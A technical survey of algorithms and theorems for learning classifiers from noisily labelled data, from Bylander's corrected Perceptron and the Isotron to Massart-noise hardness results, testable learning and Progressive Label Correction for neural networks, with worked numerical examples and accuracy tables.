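If the labels are clean, standard methods quickly find a separating hyperplane whenever one exists. When some labels are wrong, there usually isn't one. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, note that if an adversary chooses which labels to change, learning a halfspace is intractable under well-studied conjectures. Fast algorithms therefore have to exploit some regularity in the noise or in the inputs.

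### From the Perceptron to monotone noise

Rosenblatt's 1958 Perceptron keeps a vector w and predicts the positive class where ⟨w, x⟩ is above zero. After each mistake, it adds x to w if the label is positive and subtracts x if the label is negative. The mistakes eventually stop if the labels are clean and no inputs are very close to the boundary. They never stop if the labels are noisy, because the algorithm treats a correct prediction on a mislabeled input as a mistake and moves w in the wrong direction.

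Bylander (1994), in *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise*, modified the algorithm so that it works under uniform noise. Each update combines an average of misclassified examples with a correction vector, which is the average of all examples after the negative ones are multiplied by −1.

Adding the correction vector with weight ρ/(1 − 2ρ) makes the expected Perceptron update the same as with clean labels. Let c(x) be the clean label, written as +1 or −1. Before the correction, an input that w gets wrong contributes (1 − ρ)·c(x)·x to the expected update. An input that w gets right contributes −ρ·c(x)·x, since it looks like a mistake only when its label has flipped. The correction vector contributes (1 − 2ρ)·c(x)·x in both cases, so the weighted correction adds ρ·c(x)·x and changes the two contributions to c(x)·x and zero, respectively.

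Bylander's running time is polynomial, but it grows as the closest input gets nearer to the boundary. When every feature is 0 or 1, the algorithm needs about d⁴/ε² examples, times a logarithmic factor, for d features and an error of ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, d⁴/ε² is a million. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions* removes the dependence on the closest input's distance with a new method for discarding outliers.

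The cancellation is exact only if every label has the same flip probability. Bylander went on to study monotonic noise in 1997 and 1998, and Servedio, in *On PAC Learning Using Winnow, Perceptron, and a Perceptron-Like Algorithm*, found a much faster algorithm for the special case where the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The algorithm multiplies each input labelled negative by −1, then averages all the inputs. Each input has a mirror image at the same distance from the boundary and with the same flip probability, so the components parallel to the boundary cancel on average. The remaining vector is perpendicular to the boundary and has length E[(1 − 2ρ(x))·|⟨w, x⟩|], where w is now the true direction.

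Averaging can fail if the noise varies between inputs at the same distance. Suppose inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the horizontal axis is the boundary. Annotators mislabel 40% of inputs in the upper right and lower left quarters, and none elsewhere. The average then points 34 degrees away from the true direction, and the resulting classifier gets 19% of inputs wrong however many examples it is trained on.

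### The Isotron

Kalai and Sastry, in *The Isotron Algorithm*, drop the requirement that inputs be uniform on a sphere. They assume that the class probability is u(⟨w, x⟩) for some direction w and some non-decreasing curve u, both unknown. The algorithm alternates between estimating the two:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Compute the score ⟨w, x⟩ of every example and sort the examples by score.
3. Fit the non-decreasing curve from score to probability with the smallest squared error.
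4. Subtract the fitted probability from each label (1 or 0), multiply the example's x by the difference, and add the average of these products to w.
5. Return to step 2, and finally keep the round that does best on held-out examples.

Step 3 assumes nothing about the curve except its direction. Each example starts in its own pool, and the algorithm merges neighbouring pools whose average labels are in the wrong order. If the labels in order of score are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, ½, ½, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 1.

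The Perceptron's update has the same form as the Isotron's but uses a step from 0 to 1 in place of the fitted curve, so it treats every contradicting label as a full mistake. The Isotron's update allows for some contradicting labels. Where the curve is at 0.95, one negative label gives a correction of −0.95x, and nineteen positive labels on similar inputs give +0.05x each, so the corrections cancel.

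The convergence proof is easiest when the labels are the probabilities themselves. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the true w has length at most 1, and the slope of u never exceeds G. A round with mean squared error e raises the inner product of the current vector with the true w by at least e/G, and raises the squared length of the current vector by at most e. If these errors add up to E over all rounds so far, the inner product is at least E/G and the length is at most √E. The inner product cannot exceed the length, so E ≤ G². With G = 5, the total never exceeds 25, so at least one of the first 2,500 rounds has an error of 0.01 or less.

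With random labels, Kalai and Sastry's proof requires fresh examples in every round. To guarantee an average squared error of 0.01 at G = 5, it needs 20,000 rounds of about 70 billion examples each. They did not try to optimise these numbers, but the example shows that a polynomial-time guarantee can still be impractical.

### Why the Isotron tolerates noise near the boundary

Suppose the clean class probability is u(⟨w, x⟩) and the flips are boundary-consistent, with the same score ⟨w, x⟩. Menon and colleagues show that the noisy class probability is then ū(⟨w, x⟩), with the same direction w and a new non-decreasing curve ū. The Isotron does not need the curve as input, so it can learn the new one from noisy labels without estimating the flip probabilities. The earlier bounds extend its guarantee to clean labels for ranking and, when the flips do not depend on the class, for classification.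 In their tests on handwritten digits, the Isotron also beat logistic regression when they flipped labels near the boundary.

The guarantee requires the curve to be L-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than L times the change in score. Menon and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant for ū is at most the sum of the constants for u and the two flip functions, f₊ and f₋. This bound can be very loose. If u is a logistic curve, its steepest slope is 0.25, and if both flip functions are ½·exp(−|z|), each has a steepest slope of 0.5. The bound is then 1.25, but the steepest slope of ū is 0.21.

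In the running example, the clean curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so their proposition does not apply. But the noisy curve rises smoothly through one half, with a maximum slope of 5, and the Isotron's own conditions hold. Under uniform 5% noise, the curve still jumps from 0.05 to 0.95, so it cannot be Lipschitz unless there is a gap in the inputs around the boundary. With a gap of 0.1 on each side, a slope of 4.5 would be enough. Noise that reaches one half at the boundary therefore helps the Isotron meet its conditions, even though it makes error counting slow.

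The rate that Menon and colleagues quote is for a later version, the SLIsotron, which Kakade, Kalai and colleagues presented in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*. The SLIsotron fits only curves that obey the Lipschitz limit, which lets it reuse the same examples in every round. The original Isotron can overfit if it reuses examples. On 1,500 artificial examples with 500 features, of which only one mattered, the Isotron used the irrelevant features to fit the labels and had a root-mean-square error of 0.334, compared with 0.289 for the SLIsotron.

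For n examples with d features, the mean squared error in estimating the noisy class probability falls as (d/n)^(1/3), up to constants and logarithms. Kakade and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on d, and a tighter bound for a simpler algorithm that knows the curve in advance.

| What the learner knows | Squared error, for slope limit L | Examples for 0.01, with L = 5 and d = 10 |
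|---|---|---|
| The exact curve | (L²/n)^(1/2) | 250,000 |
| Only that the curve rises, with slope at most L | (d·L²/n)^(1/3) | 250 million |
| The same, in a bound without d | (L²/n)^(1/4) | 2.5 billion |

For classification, a squared error of 0.01 guarantees only that the noisy excess error is at most 20 percentage points, since the bound is twice the square root of the squared error. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes a million times as many examples. The statistical rates for error counting are much faster, but they come without a fast algorithm.

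All these bounds worsen as the curve gets steeper, and margin-dependent noise has a steep curve when it occupies only a narrow band. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly* (2025) reports an exponential improvement for S-shaped curves such as the logistic. The algorithm's running time grows as a power of the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant, rather than in proportion to the constant as in earlier work. It makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

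### Noise with a ceiling and no shape

Massart noise drops the curve relating flip probability to score and keeps only the upper bound ρ_max, so two inputs with the same score may have different flip probabilities. This removes information that the Isotron relies on, even though every label is at least as reliable as it would be under uniform noise at rate ρ_max. From here on, clean labels are deterministic, and OPT is the average flip probability, which equals the true boundary's error on noisy labels.

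Awasthi, Balcan, Haghtalab and Urner (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to OPT under Massart noise. The algorithm requires inputs spread uniformly over a ball and a sufficiently small ρ_max. They also proved that both averaging and hinge-loss minimisation can fail in this setting, however many examples there are.

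Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) say in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that proving any non-trivial guarantee for arbitrary inputs had been an open problem since the 1980s. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) solved it with a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is at most ρ_max + ε. Diochnos points out that this is the error on noisy labels, not on clean ones.

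The algorithm minimises a loss called the leaky ReLU, which at an input x equals

(1 − λ)·|⟨w, x⟩| if w contradicts the label, and −λ·|⟨w, x⟩| if it agrees.

With λ = ρ_max, the true boundary has an expected loss of at most zero at every input. An input with flip probability ρ(x) contributes (ρ(x) − ρ_max)·|⟨w, x⟩| to the expected loss if w classifies it correctly and (1 − ρ(x) − ρ_max)·|⟨w, x⟩| if not. This extends the cancellation in Bylander's update, since correctly classified inputs contribute nothing when ρ(x) = ρ_max and move w in the right direction when ρ(x) is smaller. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Bylander's 1998 work among the earlier uses of this loss.

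The factor |⟨w, x⟩| lets inputs far from the classifier's boundary outweigh those close to it. With ρ_max = 0.4 and a flip probability of 0.1 everywhere, one correctly classified input at distance 1 contributes −0.3, while ten misclassified inputs at distance 0.02 contribute 0.01 each. The total is −0.2, although ten of the eleven inputs are misclassified. The 2019 algorithm therefore uses each linear classifier only in part of the space and trains others for the rest, so it outputs a combination of halfspaces rather than a single one.

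The guarantee cannot fall below ρ_max because the algorithm has no information about where the noise is lower. Suppose ρ_max is 40%, but only 5% of labels flip in some region. A classifier that is wrong on a third of the region has a noisy error of 35% there, which is below ρ_max, so the algorithm has no basis for rejecting it.

### What the hardness results rule out

There is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat ρ_max in general. Much of it concerns statistical query algorithms, which access the data only by querying approximate averages over the examples. Gradient descent and most other practical methods can work this way. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that any such algorithm with an error below ρ_max needs either more than polynomially many queries or impractically precise answers, even when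 OPT is close to zero.

Some fast algorithms do not rely on statistical queries. Diochnos gives the example of parity functions, which can be learned from clean examples but not from statistical queries. Other work from 2022 reaches a similar hardness result for all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that a problem used in cryptography is hard.

The limit is computational rather than statistical. According to Diakonikolas and Zarifis, if no input lies within distance γ of the boundary, a learner with unlimited computing power could get within ε of OPT from about 1/((1 − 2ρ_max)·γ²·ε) examples.

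For margin-dependent noise, the general guarantee can be almost useless. In the running example, ρ_max is one half, so the guarantee is no better than guessing, although the average noise is 5%. If we remove all inputs closer than 0.1 to the boundary, ρ_max falls to 18.4% and OPT to 2.0%. A classifier that switches at 0.43 instead of 0 would still satisfy the guarantee but misclassify 18% of the remaining inputs. With one feature, the learner could avoid this problem by trying every threshold, but it could not search this way with many features and the same noise curve.

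These worst-case hardness results show that fast algorithms fail on some combinations of inputs and bounded noise, which need not resemble the errors annotators make near a boundary. SLIsotron approaches OPT in polynomial time whenever the noisy class probability is a Lipschitz, non-decreasing function of one linear score. A learner that assumes only an upper bound on the noise rate has a harder problem because it must also handle much stranger noise.

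### A gap around the boundary

Two papers from January 2025, one by Diakonikolas and Zarifis and the other by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, study Massart noise when no input lies within distance γ of the boundary. Theorists call γ the margin, which here means a gap in the inputs rather than a probability margin. The two groups independently reduced the number of examples that a fast algorithm needs to reach an error of ρ_max + ε.

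The best earlier algorithm, by Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau (2020), finds a region where the current classifier performs poorly and corrects the classifier there. Such a region may hold only a fraction ε of the inputs, and measuring the loss inside it to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples from that region. The learner must therefore draw about 1/ε³ examples in all.

Both new methods use all the examples at once and cancel the factor |⟨w, x⟩|. Dividing the leaky ReLU loss by that factor leaves a count of errors, up to a constant, which is the right target but hard to minimise. Diakonikolas and Zarifis instead divide by the distance from the previous round's boundary. This distance is fixed during the round, so the loss stays convex and ordinary gradient steps work. They treat any distance below γ/2 as γ/2 to avoid dividing by values near zero.

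Chandrasekaran and colleagues reach nearly the same place with an update they call the Perspectron. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a step size s, it is

w ← w − s·((1 − 2ρ_max)·sign⟨w, x⟩ − y)·x / (|⟨w, x⟩| + γ).

Every label pulls w towards itself, but a label that disagrees with w's prediction pulls harder than one that agrees. With ρ_max = 0.4, the strengths are 1.2 for disagreeing labels and 0.8 for agreeing ones. Suppose 40% of the labels at an input are wrong. If w classifies the input correctly, the wrong labels pull with an average strength of 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 and the correct labels with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the pulls cancel. If w classifies the input wrongly, the correct labels pull with 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and the wrong ones with 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so w moves in the right direction.

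| Method | Examples needed | For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing, error OPT + ε | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |
| Best fast algorithm before 2025, error ρ_max + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Both 2025 algorithms, error ρ_max + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

The figures omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ρ_max. Both papers cite evidence that a fast algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², even under uniform noise. If so, reducing ε to a tenth of its value requires 100 times as many examples, while an algorithm with unlimited computing time would need only ten times as many.

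The most useful result for margin-dependent noise is an extension in the paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Suppose the learner knows a curve that bounds the flip probability at each distance from the true boundary and never rises with distance. The error is then at most the average of this bound, rather than its maximum, plus ε. In the running example, with inputs closer than 0.1 to the boundary removed, this lowers the guarantee from 18.4% to 2.0%, plus ε. The actual flip probability may lie anywhere below the curve and may differ between inputs at the same distance.

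The learner needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of 1/ε² is necessary. The learner must also know the curve, and the curve must be the same on both sides of the boundary, although they prove a weaker guarantee for limited asymmetry. The gap is still necessary, because the number of examples grows without limit as γ shrinks.

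### What well-behaved inputs buy

Assumptions about the inputs can replace both the gap and the ceiling. The usual assumption is that inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a ball, or another distribution that is similarly spread out. This rules out the contrived arrangements of inputs that the hardness results rely on.

Under strong Massart noise, flips may approach one half at the boundary, but the ceiling must fall at least linearly with distance:

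ρ(x) ≤ max(½ − c·|⟨w, x⟩|, 0), for some c > 0.

The running example satisfies this condition for any c up to almost one half. With c = 0.4, the error rate can be at most 46% at distance 0.1 and 10% at distance 1, which allows for the 5% of inattentive guesses considered earlier. But if distances have no upper limit, as with Gaussian inputs, the condition allows no errors beyond distance 1/(2c), so even a tiny constant rate of inattention violates it.

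*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis, 2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within ε of OPT for boundaries through the origin, under both ordinary and strong Massart noise. The algorithm replaces the error count with a smooth S-shaped loss. This loss is not convex, but the paper proves that for well-behaved inputs, any point where the gradient nearly vanishes gives a halfspace close to the true one, so gradient descent does not get stuck far from it.

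Tsybakov noise is harder, because the nearly random labels may lie anywhere. The first algorithms rely on a test that can expose a wrong candidate. Let T(x) be any non-negative weighting of the inputs, and write labels y as +1 or −1. For the true direction w,

E[T(x)·y·⟨w, x⟩] = E[T(x)·(1 − 2ρ(x))·|⟨w, x⟩|],

which is never negative as long as no flip probability exceeds one half. For a wrong candidate v, a weighting that counts only the inputs where v and w disagree makes the corresponding average negative. Such a weighting proves that v is wrong. The difficulty is to find one without knowing w.

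The algorithm in *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* searches for the weighting among polynomials, and its running time is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. A few months later, *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* showed how to find a suitable weighting in polynomial time, where the degree of the polynomial depends on the exponent α. In 2021, Chicheng Zhang and Yinan Li gave an efficient active-learning algorithm that needs fewer labels than passive methods under two restricted forms of Tsybakov noise.

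For noise like the running example's, with α = ½, a fast algorithm can get its error within ε of the 5% average if the inputs are well-behaved and the boundary passes through the origin. The earlier guarantee, which assumed only a ceiling on the flip probability and nothing about the inputs, was 50% error.

The problem gets harder as the boundary moves away from the origin and one class becomes rare, even with Gaussian inputs and ordinary Massart noise. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known running time is d^(O(log(1/ε))), with a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms. If the exponent were exactly ln(1/ε), learning with 100 features would take about 1.6 billion steps at ε = 0.01 and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ at ε = 0.0001.

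### Checking the assumption

A guarantee that assumes Gaussian inputs does not apply when the inputs are not Gaussian, and the algorithms above do not detect this. In testable learning, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a classifier whose noisy error is at most OPT + ε with high probability, whether or not the assumptions hold. If they do hold, it must usually accept. Goel, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan achieved this in 2025 for Massart noise, Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin. In February 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the result to boundaries that need not pass through the origin.

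Their algorithm finds a candidate halfspace with an existing method and cuts the space into thin stripes parallel to its boundary. It then checks three things:

- Each stripe holds about the share of inputs that a Gaussian distribution predicts.
- Within each stripe, averages of low-degree products of the features match those of a Gaussian.
- The labels agree with the candidate often enough under every weighting by the square of a low-degree polynomial.

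The last check tests whether a better halfspace exists without identifying it. If one existed, most labels would contradict the candidate in the region where the two halfspaces disagree, and some squared polynomial would put most of its weight there. Using thin stripes simplifies the search, because within each stripe a single hyperplane separates the region of disagreement from the rest.

The number of examples needed is d raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/β², where β = 1 − 2ρ_max, and that grows further as the rarer class shrinks. The factor 1/β² is 25 when the noise ceiling ρ_max is 0.4 and 2,500 when it is 0.49. The guarantee does not cover noise that reaches one half at the boundary, as in the running example, because β is then zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid this dependence on β, even for boundaries that almost pass through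 the origin.

The checks also cannot detect a displaced boundary that all annotators share. If the annotators' random errors around that boundary are bounded, the data satisfy every assumption and the algorithm certifies the wrong boundary.

The table compares the guarantees for error on noisy labels. Inputs have d features, and "polynomial" refers to running time.

| Noise | Assumption about inputs | Error guarantee | Cost |
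|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | OPT + ε | Polynomial |
| Monotonic | Uniform on a sphere, boundary through the origin | OPT + ε | Polynomial, by simple averaging |
| Boundary-consistent, with a Lipschitz noisy curve | Bounded distance from the origin | OPT + ε | Polynomial; squared error in η̄ falls as (d/n)^(1/3) |
| Massart | Gap γ around the boundary | ρ_max + ε | Polynomial; about 1/(γ²ε²) examples |
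| Massart, under a known falling ceiling | Gap γ around the boundary | Average ceiling + ε | Polynomial; about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples |
| Massart or strong Massart | Well-behaved, boundary through the origin | OPT + ε | Polynomial |
| Tsybakov | Well-behaved, boundary through the origin | OPT + ε | Polynomial, with a degree that depends on α |
| Massart | Gaussian, boundary anywhere | OPT + ε | Quasi-polynomial |
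| Massart, with assumptions checked | Gaussian, boundary anywhere | OPT + ε, or rejection | Quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ_max)² |

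## Proofs about correcting labels during training

Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, and the guarantees for halfspaces and ideal learners do not apply to them directly. A large network minimises its loss on a finite training set and has enough parameters to memorise every label in that set, including the wrong ones. One response is to correct the labels during training, before the network has memorised them.

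### What memorisation changes

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) defines memorisation for an input that appears l times in the training data, each time with its own noisy label. In practice, the repeats are near-duplicates, such as several photographs of similar cats. A network memorises the labels if it predicts each class as often as that class occurs among them. If three such photographs are labelled "cat", "dog" and "dog", a network that has memorised the labels predicts "dog" two times in three.

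Loss correction, a standard remedy for label noise, uses known flip probabilities to adjust the loss so that its average equals the loss on clean labels. The proof requires the network's prediction to be independent of the noisy label once the true label is known. A network that has memorised the noisy label violates this condition, which undermines the correction. Liu calls this problem the "memorization paradox".

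For two classes with equal flip rates ρ, loss correction in effect changes the share q of wrong labels at an input to (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), kept between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.2, a share of one third falls to 22%, while a share of two thirds rises to 78%. The correction therefore strengthens whichever label is in the majority. Liu proves that loss correction beats plain memorisation with probability at least 1 − exp(−2l(½ − ρ)²), where l is the number of times the input appears. This bound reaches 95% after 17 appearances if ρ = 0.2 and 600 if ρ = 0.45. Rare inputs near the boundary are thus the hardest to repair, even for a learner that knows the flip rates.

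### Which labels a network fits first

Correcting labels during training relies on networks fitting most correct labels before they fit wrong ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains this order through gradients, which determine how each example changes the network's parameters. Similar inputs change the parameters in similar ways, so correct labels dominate early if they are in the majority. Once the network fits them, their gradients shrink and those of the mislabelled examples dominate.

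Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that a two-layer network trained with label noise goes through two stages. In their model, each input has one patch with a signal that identifies the class and one patch of random noise. The network first assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the noise patches of some mislabelled examples. Its error on test inputs that reuse noise patches from the training set is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates.

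However, in the proof's model, every member of a class carries an equally strong signal, so no input is harder than another. The probability that a label is flipped also depends only on the class. The proof therefore does not show that a network fits the correct label of an unusual image before the wrong label of an ordinary one.

Memorisation does not always reduce test accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small networks became less accurate on new photographs of cats and dogs as they fitted the car labels. Larger, deeper networks showed almost no decline, even after fitting all the car labels. Label correction still has to start early, because once a network has fitted every training label, its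 predictions no longer differ from any of them.

### Progressive Label Correction

Zhang and colleagues designed Progressive Label Correction for polynomial-margin diminishing noise, which may flip labels freely near η(x) = ½ but only rarely where η(x) is close to 0 or 1. Let f(x) be the network's estimate of the probability that x is positive. The method works as follows:

1. Warm up the network on the noisy labels.
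2. Wherever |f(x) − ½| is at least a high threshold θ, replace the label with the network's prediction.
3. Retrain on the new labels, and repeat step 2 until no label changes.
4. Lower θ slightly and return to step 2, down to a chosen minimum.

With θ = 0.4, the method overwrites a negative label only if f(x) is at least 0.9. With more than two classes, it compares the network's log-probabilities for the predicted class and the given label. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already used the ratio of these two probabilities, with a guarantee for a single pass. The newer method uses the labels corrected in one round to guide corrections in the next.

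### What the theorem assumes and promises

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that minimises its expected loss exactly. It also needs a consistency assumption and a spread assumption.

The consistency assumption limits the network's error at x by the share of wrong labels among inputs at least as clear as x:

|f(x) − η(x)| ≤ α · Pr[label at z is wrong, given |η(z) − ½| ≥ |η(x) − ½|] + ε.

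Here z is a random input, and a label is wrong if it differs from the Bayes classifier's prediction. The constant α is unrelated to the Tsybakov exponent. Under this assumption, wrong labels on ambiguous inputs cannot affect predictions on clearer ones.

The spread assumption requires inputs to be spread fairly evenly over all levels of ambiguity. The density of the clean probability margin |η(x) − ½| must lie between two positive constants, c_* and c^*, and ℓ is the ratio c^*/c_*. Deterministic clean labels, including those in the running example, violate this assumption because their margin is always ½.

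Under these assumptions, the final network agrees with the Bayes classifier on at least 1 − 3c^*ε of inputs. Since the margin runs from 0 to ½, c^* is at least 2. With ε = 0.02 and c^* = 2, the network may disagree with the Bayes classifier on 12% of inputs. But the inputs where they disagree all have η(x) between 0.44 and 0.56, where both predictions are almost equally accurate, so the excess error on clean labels is at most 0.7 percentage points.

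### How the pure region grows

The proof follows a "pure" region, where the network always agrees with the Bayes classifier. This region contains every input whose clean probability margin is at least e, so the margins it covers span a range of T = ½ − e. After the algorithm overwrites the labels in this region, none of them are wrong.

Now add a thin strip of slightly more ambiguous inputs, with margins between e − γ and e. In the worst case, every label in the strip is wrong. By the spread assumption, the strip holds at most ℓγ/(T + γ) of the inputs in the enlarged region. If γ = εT/(αℓ), this share is below ε/α, and the consistency assumption then limits the network's error in the strip to 2ε. The network still predicts the right class there if the margin is larger than 2ε. The strip therefore joins the pure region, and T grows by a factor of

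1 + ε/(αℓ).

The published proof allows strips up to twice as wide, which raises the error limit to 3ε. It therefore stops at a margin of 3ε, where T = ½ − 3ε.

With ε = 0.02, α = 1 and ℓ = 2, the factor is 1.01, and T grows from 0.10 to 0.44 in about 149 rounds. The network is at first reliable only where η(x) is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, but by the end only inputs with η(x) between 0.44 and 0.56 remain in doubt. The final value of T comes from the paper's Lemma 3. The main theorem, as printed, stops at T = 3ε, which would be 0.06 here, below the starting value.

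The limit on flips at clear inputs provides the initial pure region. The proof assumes that, outside the unrestricted zone, a label flips with probability at most ½ − e. The noise definition does not ensure this if c₁ is large, but starting with a smaller region solves the problem. For example, with c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 1, the condition holds where η(x) is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which gives T = 0.10.

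### What the consistency assumption hides

The proof allows arbitrary label noise near the boundary because it never uses the labels there. The network must extrapolate to classify ambiguous inputs near the boundary correctly, and the consistency assumption guarantees that it extrapolates correctly.

Suppose x is uniform between −½ and ½, with η(x) = ½ + x, and the noise flips a label exactly when |x| < 0.2. Polynomial-margin diminishing noise permits this. A fully flexible network with unlimited data learns the noisy class probability, which is ½ − x in the flipped zone, so it misclassifies 40% of inputs. Once θ falls to 0.18, progressive correction starts to replace the remaining correct labels near the edge of the zone with wrong ones.

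Logistic regression on x would place the boundary at 0 in the first pass, before any labels are corrected, because its predicted probability must either rise or fall over the whole range of x. The consistency assumption rules out the flexible network, but we cannot determine from noisy labels alone whether the assumption holds for a given network. The same labels could have arisen without any flips if the clean class probability really did reverse near the middle.

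Overwriting labels creates a further difficulty. Suppose η(x) = 0.8 in part of the pure region, where every label is now positive. The assumption requires f(x) to stay near 0.8, but training a flexible network with the usual logistic loss would move f(x) towards 1. The predicted class would still be right, but the network's confidence would no longer measure how ambiguous the input is. The proof needs confidence to measure ambiguity because the algorithm selects labels by |f(x) − ½|, while the pure region depends on |η(x) − ½|.

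*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a different correction theorem, based on an "expansion" assumption. Roughly, inputs with wrong labels must have enough neighbours with correct ones, and the model must usually give neighbours the same prediction. The assumption describes more concretely how correct labels spread, but a region where all the labels are wrong, as in the example above, can violate it.

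The theorem for Progressive Label Correction also does not cover memorisation. It assumes a network that minimises its expected loss over unlimited data, and such a network has no finite set of labels to memorise. The theorem therefore cannot be used to decide when to end warm-up in practice. Zhang and colleagues leave the number of examples needed to future work.

### A finite-sample result

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) gives a finite-sample guarantee in a simpler setting. Uniform noise flips labels with probability p, and a gap separates the two classes. A linear classifier learns from the noisy labels by averaging, then replaces every label with its own prediction and learns again from the new labels.

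For d features, and ignoring constants, they prove that retraining helps if p is close enough to ½ and the number of examples lies between

d·log(d/(1 − 2p)²)/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)².

With d = 100 and p = 0.4, this range runs from about 20,000 to 250,000 examples.

The first classifier is more likely to be wrong about inputs near the boundary, so replacing the labels with its predictions turns uniform noise into noise that depends on distance. This is an improvement if few inputs lie near the boundary. In an example with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%, but it made no difference when the classes were closer together. If the original noise is concentrated near the boundary, retraining has fewer distant errors to remove, and the theorem does not cover that case.

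### Telling hard inputs from wrong labels

Knowing the class probabilities exactly is not enough to tell which labels are wrong. If η(x) = 0.99 and 5% of labels flip, 84% of the labels that contradict the Bayes classifier are flips, and the rest are correct labels from the less likely class. If η(x) = 0.6 and 30% of labels flip, only 39% of the contradicting labels are flips, so overwriting all of them would remove more correct labels than wrong ones.

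Natural exceptions can also outnumber flipped labels far from the boundary. Polynomial-margin diminishing noise requires this where η(x) is close enough to 0 or 1. Overwriting these exceptions does not harm classification, but it removes the evidence of how common they are.

Another problem is that real networks learn hard inputs slowly. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of moles, one correctly labelled but hard to learn and the other mislabelled as melanoma. The network's uncertainty alone could not reliably distinguish such cases. Its predictions during training were more informative, because they usually continued to differ from a wrong label but sometimes matched the correct label of a hard image.

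The Area Under the Margin, which Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, also follows an example through training. It averages the margin over training, where the margin is the network's raw score for the given label minus its highest raw score for any other label. A negative average suggests a wrong label. But in tests with artificially flipped labels, *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) found that the averages for correct and wrong labels overlapped moderately under ordinary training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that the quality of such training records is closely tied to how well the classifier performs, so its settings need careful tuning.

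### Accuracy on real data

Zhang and colleagues reported these test accuracies in 2021:

| Data set | Wrong training labels | Standard training | Best earlier method they compared | Progressive Label Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | about 40% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Food-101N, food photographs from the web | about 20% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| ANIMAL-10N, ten easily confused animals | about 8% | 79.4% | 81.8% | 83.4% |

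The gains over standard training are substantial, but the half-point lead on Clothing1M is small for a test set of 10,000 images, where chance typically shifts a score by about 0.4 points. The results also do not confirm the noise model. Chen and colleagues found many systematic errors in Clothing1M, and such errors need not lie near any boundary. ANIMAL-10N is more relevant to the boundary hypothesis because people labelled animals that look alike, but higher accuracy does not show which labels the method corrected.

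### Later methods

In *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Dynamic Distribution Calibration*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) start from the same noise family and argue that label correction mainly repairs labels far from the boundary. They assume that, before any flips, the network's internal features follow a Gaussian distribution within each class. After each round of correction, they estimate these distributions and draw extra training examples from them. One version gives outliers less weight when estimating the class means, and another widens the estimated spread to make the extra examples more varied.

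The theorem reduces the bound on disagreement with the Bayes classifier by a factor ξ below 1 that depends on the noise. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 74.4% on Clothing1M, and from 63.9% to 65.1% on a 50-class version of WebVision, a collection of web images. Near the boundary, the method depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because down-weighting outliers cannot show which label is right for an input midway between two class centres. Such an input is no more of an outlier in one class than in the other. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also fits a Gaussian model to network features, but uses it to find mislabelled examples.

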